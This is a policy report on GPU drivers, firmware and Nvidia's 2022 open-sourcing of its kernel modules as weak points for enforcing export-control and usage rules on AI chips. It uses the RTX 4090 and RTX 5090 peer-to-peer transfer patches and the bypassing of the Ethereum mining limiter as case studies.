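# GPU Drivers and Compute Libraries as Weak Points for Enforcing Rules on AI Chips

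## The software between an AI program and the chip, and who controls it

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic behind machine-learning models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for drawing images but also suit any task made up of many similar calculations done at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of the GPUs in data centres. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of GPUs or more, and very few firms can make them, so governments have come to see controlling the chips as a way to control AI. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the restrictions a year later.

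Export controls of this kind apply when a chip is sold. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), neither the exporter nor the US Commerce Department can reliably find out who holds a chip once it has gone abroad. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

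In this report, a chip rule is a legal or contractual limit on where an AI chip may run, who may use it, or how much it may be used, and the rule applies wherever the chip goes. Enforcing one by technical means requires turning it into code, which can run inside the chip or in software already on the server. The quickest option is the server software, either in the GPU driver, which programs and the operating system use to control the chip, or in a library such as those in Nvidia's CUDA platform.

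### What the rules are meant to do

A location rule keeps chips out of certain countries. In the scheme CNAS describes, servers in known places send the chip a short message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away.

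Under a licence rule, the chip works only while it has a valid permit. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives a sample permit that lets one named chip run for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, or roughly a week at the speed of a current GPU.

A usage cap limits how much computing power an owner can combine. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss one such cap, a limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed. The owner could still run smaller jobs but would struggle to assemble a supercomputer for training a frontier model.

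A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The government revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU's AI Act still imposes duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these thresholds depend on figures that developers supply. A meter in the chip could give regulators a measurement to check those figures against.

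### One matrix multiplication, from Python to silicon

Most of the computation in large language models is multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at over 90% of floating-point operations. Suppose a researcher writes one line of Python that multiplies two large matrices with PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework for building neural networks. The host is the server that the GPU is plugged into, which has its own central processor (CPU) and operating system. The owner is whoever holds that server and has full administrator rights on it, lawfully or not.

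PyTorch runs on the host's CPU. It selects a routine to handle the two matrices based on their shapes and number formats. Anyone can download its source code, change it and run the result.

To multiply large matrices on an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch normally calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's compute library (a collection of ready-made GPU routines) for matrix arithmetic. Part of cuBLAS runs on the CPU and picks the fastest routine for the given matrices. The routines themselves are machine code for the GPU. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) located that machine code in the GPU's memory while PyTorch was running a model. Nvidia ships cuBLAS only in compiled form, so it takes a lot of work to alter. But programs don't have to use cuBLAS, and the chip's owner can replace it with another library.

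cuBLAS next asks the CUDA runtime to start the chosen routine. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, made up of a language, a compiler, libraries and the user-space driver, and the runtime is the library in it that programs usually call. It passes the request to the user-space driver, which does the real translation: where the routine sits in GPU memory, where the matrices are, and how many parallel threads should work on them all become commands in the GPU's own format. Runtime and user-space driver both run on the CPU as ordinary program code. Nvidia writes them and keeps the source closed, but they are files on the owner's disk, and the owner can modify, delete or replace them.

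An ordinary program cannot take control of the hardware by itself. It depends on the kernel module, the part of the driver that runs on the CPU with the operating system's full privileges. According to Lin and colleagues, the module allocates GPU memory, manages command submission, and sets up the page tables that keep programs' data separate. These modules are large. In *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments*, Metzger, Markettos and colleagues (2025) mention one in Linux with more than three million lines of code, and note that all major operating systems give the low-level GPU driver kernel privileges.

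Full privileges protect the module from ordinary users but not from the administrator, who decides which modules the operating system loads. Nvidia published the source of its Linux kernel module in 2022. Metzger and colleagues moved the low-level driver for an Arm Mali GPU out of the kernel and ran most of it as an ordinary process, and their computing benchmarks took on average only 7.9% longer. They wanted to protect the operating system from bugs in the driver, and a Mali is a far simpler device than a data-centre GPU. Still, the driver's privileges on the host came from the operating system, and whoever controlled the operating system could change them.

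Below the kernel module, the code runs on the GPU itself. Recent Nvidia GPUs contain a small processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), that does much of what the driver once did on the CPU. It initialises and configures the chip and manages its resources, mostly before any multiplication starts. The GSP runs device firmware, which is code for small processors inside the GPU. Nvidia signs this firmware. The owner can send it requests and decline updates, but cannot run an altered version as long as the chip's signature check holds.

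The GPU's hardware does the multiplication itself. It reads its commands, fetches the matrices and spreads the work over its tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single step. A hardware memory unit checks each address against the page tables. Nvidia fixed the layout of these circuits before manufacture, so no software download can alter them. An owner who wants to change how they behave needs physical access to the chip and usually a laboratory.

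### Four terms from firmware security

The policy literature does not always distinguish firmware from other software. CNAS, in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), asks what would follow if new export rules could reach chips through "a simple software update" backed by secure hardware, and O'Gara and colleagues count changes to both firmware and drivers as software updates. The distinction matters a great deal for enforcement because different people approve the code. The owner can easily modify or replace software on the host, as Petrie and Aarne note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), but a device with secure boot runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

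Signed firmware carries a digital signature, a number that only someone with the manufacturer's secret key can compute for that exact code. The chip can verify this signature, and secure boot is the start-up check that blocks firmware without a valid one.

Rollback protection blocks older firmware, even if it is signed, using a counter in the chip that only goes up. Without it, an owner could reinstall a genuine release from before the rule existed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls it a critical component where firmware-based rules must change over time.

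Attestation is a report on the chip's identity and firmware, signed with a key held inside the chip. An outsider can verify the signature, so they do not need to trust the host that the report travels through.

Petrie infers from Nvidia's product brief for the H100, a data-centre GPU launched in 2022, that the chip already has secure boot and rollback protection. It is less clear how well these protections withstand an owner with physical access to the chip, and Petrie and Aarne warn that secure boot does not fully resist physical attack.

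### The argument from the owner's control

The case against putting a chip rule in the driver or a library is short enough to set out as premises and a conclusion:

1. The owner has full administrator rights on the host.
2. Those rights are enough to remove or replace any code on the host, from PyTorch down to the kernel module, and to decide what the remaining code gets to see: the clock, the network address, the replies of other programs.
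3. The GPU carries out well-formed commands without establishing that unaltered vendor software sent them.
4. A check in host code works only if the code runs as written and receives true answers.

It follows that a check in host code binds only the owners who leave it alone.

The argument's logic is hard to fault, so any disagreement is about the factual claim that a GPU will run well-formed commands from any sender. This claim is about present-day chips, and the best test of it is whether people outside the vendor have written working drivers. A manufacturer could also make it false by designing a chip that requires proof of where commands came from before running them, but then the chip would enforce the rule instead of the software on the host.

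Administrator rights may also give less control than they seem to. Windows, for instance, checks the signatures of drivers, but Metzger and colleagues consider this a low hurdle, and the owner installed the operating system that does the checking. Closed source code slows people down, but Rohlf (2024), writing about firmware, expects a state-level attacker to extract the code and study it for flaws however the vendor obscures it. Host software is easier to get at than firmware.

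A more serious exception is the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the administrator is not supposed to be able to alter. Monfared and colleagues consider, among other cases, a host that has such an area but whose GPU is untrusted. Part of the second premise does not apply to this kind of host. The rule is then only as strong as the CPU maker's hardware, because the driver alone adds no protection.

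Falsified readings deserve as much attention as deleted code. Monfared and colleagues write that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the usage counters on current GPUs, so a meter inside the chip does little for a regulator if its reading passes through the host unsigned. Cluster management tools have a similar weakness. Nvidia's can show an operator in detail how the machines are connected, and they may be the easiest solution if the owner cooperates. But O'Gara and colleagues doubt that anyone could use them to enforce a limit securely without leaving openings for cheap tampering.

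If a program on the host checks location by looking up the server's network address, the owner can make it find an address in any country. If the chip instead signs its reply to a distant server with a key the owner cannot read, the host can delay the reply but cannot forge one. The server judges distance by how long the reply takes, so a delay makes the chip look farther away than it is. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could then treat the chip as being in a forbidden place if the timing cannot rule it out. Although it takes more than editing a file, the owner could still fake the chip's location, for instance by using a private line faster than the public internet.

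All of this concerns the chip's owner, who may not be the person running the program. A cloud company's customers often have no administrator rights on the host, so if the company wants to follow a rule, a check in its drivers can hold them to it quite well. Petrie and Aarne accept that cloud providers could serve as trusted intermediaries for domestic regulation, but add that an agreement between rival states may have no intermediary that every party trusts.

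### Failing open and failing closed

Besides where they run, checks differ in what happens when they are missing. If a check is fail-open, the chip still runs when the check is absent or gets no answer, whereas with a fail-closed check the chip runs only if the check passes.

Monitoring software that the owner chooses to install, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, fails open, meaning that the GPU keeps running at the same speed if the owner removes the software. An outsider may learn something from the missing reports.

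In Petrie's licensing design, the firmware looks for a valid, unused licence at start-up, and without one the chip will not complete any computation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise describes chips that make themselves inoperable if they cannot confirm their authorised status. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) moves the check deeper into the hardware, with thousands of security blocks spread through the chip, each of which halts essential operations unless it receives current authorisation.

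Even a strict driver cannot enforce a licence requirement on a GPU's owner if the owner can replace the driver. Suppose the kernel module refuses to start the GPU without a licence. The module fails closed, but the GPU itself does not require a licence, so the owner can load a different module and use the GPU anyway. The system as a whole therefore fails open. For it to fail closed against the owner, the check has to be in a component the owner cannot replace.

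A licence that fails closed can help enforce reporting that fails open. Petrie and Aarne sketch a scheme in which software gathers evidence of how the chips are used, and the regulator renews each chip's licence only after auditors have received that evidence. If the owner deletes the reporting software, the chips run only until their current licences expire.

If a check fails closed, a fault in the checking circuitry can block legitimate work, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges. O'Gara and colleagues point out that even a small rate of false alarms becomes an operational problem in a cluster of thousands of chips. Vendors therefore have ordinary commercial reasons to prefer checks that fail open.

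### One-off cost and cost per chip

Any check can be broken, so it makes sense to ask how much breaking it costs and how that cost grows with the number of chips. Petrie thinks the most important attacks to guard against are those an owner could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. The following calculation, which uses invented prices, shows why.

If a team spends $2 million changing a piece of host software so that a rule no longer applies, the cost spread over 10,000 chips is $200 a chip. Extending the change to another 10,000 chips costs almost nothing, because copying software is free. If the rule can be reached only by laboratory work on each chip, at $5,000 a chip, the same 10,000 chips cost $50 million. Laboratory work is cheaper below 400 chips, but nobody trains a frontier model on so few. O'Gara and colleagues refer to clusters with more than 100,000 H100s. At 100,000 chips, the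 software change would still cost $2 million, or $20 a chip, while the laboratory work would cost $500 million.

Rohlf says that an attacker's effort should ideally rise in proportion to the number of chips. He also shows why moving a rule into the chip does not guarantee this. If every chip carries the same firmware with the same programming flaw, an attacker who finds the flaw once can use it on all of them. He contrasts this with a chip protected by a unique key, which an attacker must extract with custom equipment, one chip at a time. Signed firmware keeps the owner from rewriting the code, but it does not by itself force an attacker to repeat the work for each chip.

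The sum is also based on the owner having to defeat the check on every chip, which may not be necessary to get around a cap on cluster size. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a few compromised devices could pass the averaged results of each training step between clusters that are supposed to be separate. If a handful of chips is enough, even an attack with a high cost per chip becomes affordable.

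### Three kinds of owner

The importance of the argument from control depends on who the owner is and what they stand to lose. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes three settings that later work has adopted. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to being caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and do not care whether they are caught.

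A large cloud company in a country that supports the rule is a fair example of the minimally adversarial owner. It could remove a check from its drivers, but it would gain little, hundreds of employees might notice, and it could lose contracts and its licence. For such a company, host software can be a sensible way to apply a chip rule. The software catches mistakes and makes compliance easy, while the law compels the company to comply.

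A covert owner wants the rule to appear to be in force. Removing the monitoring software would expose the owner, who would naturally leave it running and feed it false answers instead. Unsigned reports from the host therefore help very little against this owner. Attestation is much more useful, because the host can pass on the chip's signature but cannot produce it. Physical inspection also helps if tampering leaves traces. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evident hardware sufficient for verification, where the aim is to ensure that nobody can interfere with a large number of devices unnoticed.

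A smuggler who has already got the chips across a border is an open adversary. Evidence of tampering does not deter someone who is already breaking the law and is beyond its reach. Only a fail-closed check inside the chip, which blocks operation unless the check passes, can still constrain the smuggler, and it has to withstand an owner with tools, time and many spare chips to practise on. CNAS says that designers of commercial security features do not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and that the features need hardening before anyone relies on them for export controls.

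Ansari instead divides adversaries into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states, and argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident but need not be tamper-proof. Those categories mainly reflect owners' means, whereas the CNAS settings classify owners by how much they mind being caught, which is more useful when the rule sits in software that any administrator can replace. A state with vast resources may behave as a covert adversary for as long as it values a treaty, but it may also leave the treaty and keep its chips. This is why Petrie and Aarne want hardware that can permanently disable the accelerator when someone tampers with it, at least where the promise concerns what an owner will do in future.

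## What Nvidia opened in 2022 and what stayed closed

Until 2022 Nvidia shipped its Linux driver as compiled code and kept the source closed, citing trade secrets and proprietary technology (Killian, 2022, *NVIDIA Embraces Open Source GPU Kernel Drivers, Starting In The Datacenter*). In May 2022 it announced in *NVIDIA Releases Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* that it would publish the source of one part of the driver, the Linux kernel modules, with every driver release starting with R515. Users can take the code under either the GPL or the MIT licence, two standard open-source licences that let anyone change the code and share the result.

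The release covered GPUs from the Turing generation (2018) onwards. Nvidia considered the code ready for production on Turing and Ampere (2020) data-centre GPUs, but only alpha quality on consumer and workstation cards. The user-space driver stayed closed.

Nvidia said that opening the kernel module would let developers trace how it handled their programs and find faults sooner, let Linux distributors package and sign the driver themselves, and improve the driver's quality and security through outside review. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Open-Sources Linux Drivers* (2022) identified supercomputers and large data centres, which mostly run Linux, as a main target. Killian found the timing hard to explain and wondered whether the LAPSUS$ hackers, who had stolen data from Nvidia early in 2022, had played a part. But the technical groundwork began before the theft, as Nvidia had spent about a year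 moving driver functions from the host to the GPU.

### How the GSP made publication possible

Turing was the first generation with a GSP, which can take over the management work that the driver used to do on the host's CPU. According to an Nvidia note in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, the core of the driver, which Nvidia calls the Resource Manager, is now split between the host CPU and the GSP. The host portion sends requests, and the GSP portion carries them out.

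Nvidia moved driver code to the GSP gradually. In driver release 470, only "a few select products" used the GSP by default, according to *Chapter 41. GSP Firmware* in Nvidia's manual. The blog threedots.ovh put the GSP firmware in the first R515 driver at 39 MB, so a lot of code had already moved by then. By release 575, every GPU from Turing on used the GSP by default, according to Nvidia's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*.

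Nvidia says this phased move made the published modules ready for production in data centres. In an early manual, it adds that the modules depend on the GSP and so cannot support GPUs older than Turing. It is reasonable to infer that Nvidia moved its secrets into firmware so that it could publish the rest, though it does not claim this in either place. Once the management code is in compiled firmware, the host source code reveals much less of what Nvidia had refused to show.

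*What happened in IoT this May?*, a 2022 news round-up on Ubuntu's forum, included the complaint that most of a modern graphics driver is still in closed firmware and user-space components.

### From an option to the only choice

At first the installer chose the closed modules unless users selected the open ones, which still lacked some display, power-management and virtualisation features. Two years later, Nvidia announced in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024) that the open modules performed at least as well as the closed ones and would become the default with release R560.

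Blackwell, which followed Hopper in data centres, and all later GPU generations work only with the open modules. Nvidia's current manual lists the closed modules as supporting only the Turing, Ampere, Ada and Hopper generations. Confidential Computing, a mode that protects a cloud customer's data on the GPU from the people who run the server, also requires the open modules. The open modules do not work with the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, which came before Turing. Nvidia's *Unix graphics feature deprecation schedule* lists R580 as the last driver series to support those older GPUs.

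The owner of an H100, a Hopper chip, can install either the open or the closed kernel modules, while a Blackwell chip runs only on the open ones, whose source anyone can download. If Nvidia wrote a chip rule into the closed modules alone, the rule wouldn't apply to Blackwell chips, and an H100 owner could avoid it by choosing the open modules in the installer. Withholding the source of the closed modules doesn't hide much either, because Nvidia builds both versions from the same source code.

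### Which parts the owner can change

The table shows what is open and what is closed for a recent data-centre GPU. "Who may alter it" refers to who can do so in practice, even though Nvidia's licence terms restrict changes to its closed software.

| Part | Source published | Who may alter it | Signature checked by the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel modules | Yes, since R515 (open version, Turing and later) | The owner, and the licence permits it | No |
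| User-space driver | No | The owner, by changing the compiled file | No |
| CUDA libraries | Mostly not; cuBLAS comes only in compiled form | The owner, who can also replace them | No |
| GSP firmware | No | Only Nvidia, though the owner chooses which release to load | Yes, whenever the host loads it |
| Start-up firmware in the card's ROM | No | Only Nvidia | Yes |

In 2022 Nvidia opened the source code of its kernel modules and kept the rest of the driver closed. The boundary that matters for enforcement is lower in the stack, between the software on the host and the firmware.

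The kernel modules Nvidia published do not handle most CUDA requests. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) explains that the closed user-space driver handles them itself. It writes commands to memory and notifies the GPU directly, because going through the operating system each time would be slow. The kernel module only sets up this route, so a usage meter there would miss most of the commands unless Nvidia redesigned the route.

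### Firmware that arrives with the driver

The GSP firmware comes in the driver package and is not stored on the GPU. The installer puts the firmware files on the host's disk with the rest of the driver. Nvidia's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*, from the manual for the later release 595.84, still describes firmware files "distributed with the driver".

On a Hopper GPU the loading works as follows, according to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, and the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*:

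1. When the GPU receives power, a small security processor inside it starts from code in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture.
2. The kernel module on the host takes two firmware images from the driver package and places them in the host's ordinary memory.
3. The module tells the security processor where to find the first image and passes along its signature.
4. The security processor checks the signature and, if it is valid, starts the first image.
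5. The first image copies the second, the main GSP firmware, into the GPU's own memory, checks it and starts it.

The host sends the firmware to the chip, but the chip controls whether it runs. Ampere GPUs check the firmware in more steps. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, read-only code in the chip verifies a loader, which then verifies the GSP firmware.

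In the Hopper procedure, the host supplies both the signature and the public key used to check it. Anyone can produce a matching signature and key, so the check is only useful if the chip also confirms that the key is Nvidia's. Chips usually do this by comparing the key with a fingerprint fixed in the hardware, a step that the kernel documentation's short account omits.

Some firmware is stored on the card itself. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes one such program on Ampere cards, which is signed and stored in a ROM chip with other start-up code. By the time the host loads its driver, the program has already started and verified other small processors on the GPU.

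A rule in the firmware stored in the card's ROM would be present from the factory, whatever the owner installs, but changing it later would mean rewriting the ROM of a card that the owner holds. With GSP firmware, Nvidia could add a rule to chips it sold years ago by including it in the next driver, but the rule would reach only the owners who install that driver. Others could keep using the previous package unless rollback protection blocked it.

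Nvidia has some leverage over chip owners because it requires all parts of the driver to come from the same release, so an owner who wants the newest CUDA features must also install the newest firmware. This is a strong incentive to update for a cloud company, but a weak one for a smuggler whose current software already trains models.

The owner of a Blackwell chip can't avoid a check in the GSP firmware by leaving the firmware out, because the open modules can't run the GPU without it. The owner of an older GPU may be able to. The manual for release 575 documents an option to turn the GSP firmware off, and in the current manual Nvidia compares the open modules with closed ones running in that mode. Where the option works, the host's CPU does the management work instead, and a rule written into the GSP firmware would never run.

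Delivery through the driver also makes the firmware easy to study. The state-level attacker Rohlf had in mind would not need to extract the file because it is already on the host, and the signature that protects the code from changes does not stop anyone from reading it. An analysis on threedots.ovh identified the file as a standard executable and listed its internal sections.

### The 2024 case of direct transfers between GPUs

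GPUs that train a model together exchange data constantly. Inside a server, they can send it directly to one another or pass it through the host's memory, which requires copying it twice. Nvidia's driver did not allow direct transfers on the RTX 4090, a consumer card from 2022. In the PyTorch forum thread *DDP training on RTX 4090 (ADA, cu118)*, a user relayed a statement from Nvidia that the card did not support them. Earlier drivers had reported the feature as available, and Nvidia promised that future ones would report it as unavailable.

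In 2024 a start-up released a modified copy of Nvidia's open kernel module that let RTX 4090s exchange data directly with each other, which the hardware could already do. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites the case in arguing against export controls that rely on hardware thresholds. The paper calls the block a "soft lock" in Nvidia's proprietary drivers, although the code it cites is a modified version of Nvidia's open module. Chinese firms were reportedly already using consumer cards in AI data centres, and the paper warns that such modifications could make those data centres more effective.

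They gave no measurements, but Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) later did in *Puro-2B*. The team trained a language model with about two billion parameters at Tsinghua University in Beijing on up to 96 RTX 5090s, the successor card. Nvidia's driver does not allow direct transfers on this card either, so the team used a modified open module to restore them. Two-way traffic between two GPUs rose from 32 to 111 gigabytes per second, and the delay fell from 14.3 to 0.4 microseconds. When eight GPUs in one server combined their results, as they do in training, the transfer rate rose from 14.75 to 27.34 gigabytes per second.

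This case is directly relevant to the usage cap that O'Gara and colleagues discuss, because Nvidia's own driver enforced a limit on fast exchange between chips. The limit lasted until somebody edited the published code, and others could then reuse the edited version. Nvidia had commercial reasons for the restriction and may not have tried hard to defend it, so the case is weak evidence about checks built to resist attack. But a more elaborate check in the same module would have the same problem, because the chip's owner could delete it too.

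The modified module could only enable features the hardware already had. The RTX 5090 lacks NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs, and software cannot add it. Luo and colleagues list the H200, a data-centre GPU, at 900 gigabytes per second between GPUs, about eight times the speed they reached. They also say the RTX 5090's tensor cores are artificially limited to half speed in one common mode of arithmetic, but they do not report trying to lift that limit.

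### Did publication create the weakness?

As soon as Nvidia announced the release, people worried that open code would make the driver's restrictions easier to remove. One reader commented under the Tom's Hardware report that anyone could now easily remove the limiter that slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of Nvidia's cards. If publication were the problem, governments could ask Nvidia to close the source again and then put chip rules in the driver.

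The Tsinghua cluster is a fairly direct test of whether keeping a driver closed protects the limits in it. A second restriction on the same cards forced GPUs in different servers to exchange data through host memory, and it was in the user-space driver, which Nvidia has never opened. Luo and colleagues, a university group mainly interested in cheap training, bypassed it with what they call a minimal change to the compiled file. Across 24 GPUs in three servers, the rate at which the cards combined their results rose from about 8.9 to 19.9 gigabytes per second.

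The argument from the owner's control does not depend on published source, but publication made the driver easier to study and alter. Yan and colleagues wanted to see which hardware commands the closed user-space driver produces. That driver cannot reach the GPU until the kernel module has set up access, so they altered the open module to pause the driver whenever it submitted work, and copied out the commands. They read the commands using the format given in Nvidia's published files. They then sent their own commands to the GPU's copying hardware without going through CUDA, and it moved the data just the same. This supports the premise that a GPU executes well-formed commands from any sender, at least for data transfers. Without the published module, a researcher would have had to work out much of this from compiled code.

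Opening the kernel modules may have helped developers share changes even more than it helped them make changes. The GPL and MIT licences allow anyone to distribute a modified kernel module, so the start-up could release its version openly and the Tsinghua team could build on a modified driver. Luo and colleagues write that Nvidia's licence terms prevent them from giving details of the change to the closed user-space driver, so another laboratory that wants the same result has to find the method elsewhere or work it out again.

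Closing the source of future modules would therefore restore some of the one-off cost, which could deter a small company or a curious administrator, but it would add almost nothing to the cost per chip. Nvidia also cannot recall the copies it has already released.

### The security case for open code

Open code has also helped people who look for flaws in order to get them fixed. Yan and colleagues report a growing body of research on Nvidia's kernel driver since 2022, much of it about security. It includes work on detecting malicious activity on a GPU from the driver's state, and on information leaks between customers who share a GPU.

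Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined Confidential Computing on the H100 and identified six routes by which data travels between the protected virtual machine and the GPU. They could assess five of them by adding their own monitoring to the open modules. They had to mark the security of the sixth as unknown because it runs through the CUDA runtime and the user-space driver, which are both closed. On one of the five, which carries requests to the GSP, the contents were encrypted but much of the accompanying information was not, so a hostile host could follow which requests the driver made and perhaps reorder them. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

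Attackers can read the same source. But Nvidia requires the open modules for Confidential Computing, so it evidently does not rely on the secrecy of this code to protect customers' data. Open source would also help a regulator or a treaty partner, who could read a reporting program's code, compile it and compare the result with what a cooperative owner has installed.

Outsiders cannot inspect the GSP firmware or the other code inside the chip this way. A rule would be better placed in that code because the chip's owner cannot change it. Gu and colleagues had to infer what the GPU's internal processors do from intercepted messages and from Nvidia's patents, which they found abstract and hard to interpret. A government that wanted to certify a rule in the firmware would need Nvidia to show it the source code.

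## Product limits that vendors placed in drivers

The block on direct transfers between consumer GPUs is one of many limits that Nvidia has put on its products for commercial reasons. Chip makers often sell one design at several prices and hold back features on the cheaper versions, and the driver is an inexpensive place to do this. Buyers can then gain financially by removing the limit. Their attempts are a rough natural experiment for chip rules, because the company knew its hardware better than anyone else but no longer controlled the machines it was trying to limit. The best-documented contest began in 2021 over cryptocurrency mining.

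### The limit on Ethereum mining

Until September 2022, anyone with a GPU could earn units of the cryptocurrency Ethereum by mining, which meant winning a guessing race against other computers. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) describes how a computer makes each guess. The computer picks a number, scrambles it with data from the latest block of transactions, and uses the result to choose a place in a dataset of about 4 gigabytes. It mixes in what it reads there, uses the new result to choose the next place, and repeats this 64 times. If the final value falls below a set threshold, the guess wins. The number of guesses per second, called the hash rate, depends mainly on how fast the card can read its memory.

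*NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) reports that in early 2021 a top consumer card could earn about $15 a day and miners were buying cards by the pallet. On 18 February, Nvidia announced a mining limit for its next card, the RTX 3060, which went on sale a week later. According to *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), the driver would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by around 50%. In the same announcement, Nvidia introduced CMP cards, which were meant for miners and have no display outputs.

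Nvidia said it wanted to keep cards available for gamers. Smith and Cutress also saw commercial reasons: separate mining cards let Nvidia set separate prices, and they would not flood the second-hand gaming market when mining became unprofitable. Xing puts Nvidia's cryptocurrency-related revenue at $550 million in its 2022 fiscal year.

Nvidia did not publish how the driver recognised mining. Recognising it was probably not hard, because Ethereum mining consists almost entirely of reading memory at random places, which few games or other programs do. When Nvidia later extended the limit to more cards, Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070* that he had not seen it slow anything other than mining on an RTX 3060.

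Smith and Cutress doubted that the limit would last. They wrote that miners needed to alter only one driver, which would then work for every RTX 3060. Nvidia's head of communications, Bryan Del Rizzo, replied that the limit did not rely on driver code alone. He said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware prevented anyone from removing it, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*. If the handshake worked as he described, the RTX 3060 would be an exception to the premise that a GPU carries out commands without checking what software sent them.

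Nvidia was the first to undo its own mining limit. In March 2021 it gave developers and Windows testers a driver, release 470.05, that lacked part of the limiting code. Two hardware news sites found that an RTX 3060 mined at its full rate with this driver. Nvidia confirmed that it had accidentally included internal development code and withdrew the release, but copies were already circulating. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported this on 16 March, 19 days after the card went on sale. The driver carried Nvidia's genuine signature and had no expiry date, so miners could use it indefinitely.

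The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while most industrial miners used Linux, and because some of its other checks for mining still worked. But Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 made about $5 a day in profit. Halving the hash rate would remove at least half of that, so an operator with 10,000 cards would lose $25,000 a day or more. At that scale, even an expensive way around the hash rate limit would pay for itself within months.

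### Two more versions, and a full recovery

In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and had their boxes labelled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. The change did not affect cards already sold, whose owners could keep using their existing drivers, which lacked the limit, as Smith and Cutress had pointed out in February.

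Nvidia closed that gap on the new cards with start-up firmware that rejects drivers older than release 466.71. The chips also had new model numbers, according to Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA announces 'Lite Hash Rate' anti-mining refresh* (2021). The driver that Nvidia had released by mistake has a higher release number than the minimum, so comparing release numbers alone would not have blocked it. Nvidia has not explained what else the cards checked.

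The second version worked better than the first. Miners did not get back up to 70% of the original performance until August 2021, according to ForkLog's chronology. Other developers used the remaining 30% to mine a second currency at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. On 7 May 2022, just under a year after the LHR cards appeared, a mining company published a post, reproduced by The Cryptonomist, announcing software that restored the full rate on nearly all of them.

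Tom's Hardware tested the software on an RTX 3080 Ti, and the hash rate rose from 77 million to between 108 and 110 million guesses per second. The testers had no unrestricted card to compare it with, because every RTX 3080 Ti left the factory with the limit. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) later reported that the owner of another RTX 3080 Ti installed a new Nvidia driver in October 2022, found the limit gone, and measured 112 million guesses per second. The software had therefore restored nearly the full rate in May. The starting figure of 77 million is about 70% of the full rate, so Tom's Hardware was probably measuring from the partial recovery of 2021 rather than from the limiter's original 50%.

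The first full recovery of mining speed did not cover the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, two models released in 2022 with a third version of the limit. Later in May, the same company, NiceHash, restored about 90% of their mining speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

Nvidia responded that month with a driver that restored the limit on some cards. Murtaza (2022) noted in *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter* that owners could decline the update and keep the previous driver. By October Nvidia had apparently dropped the limit, although TechPowerUp's report relies on a single owner's test. The limit no longer had a purpose by then, because Ethereum had stopped using mining in September.

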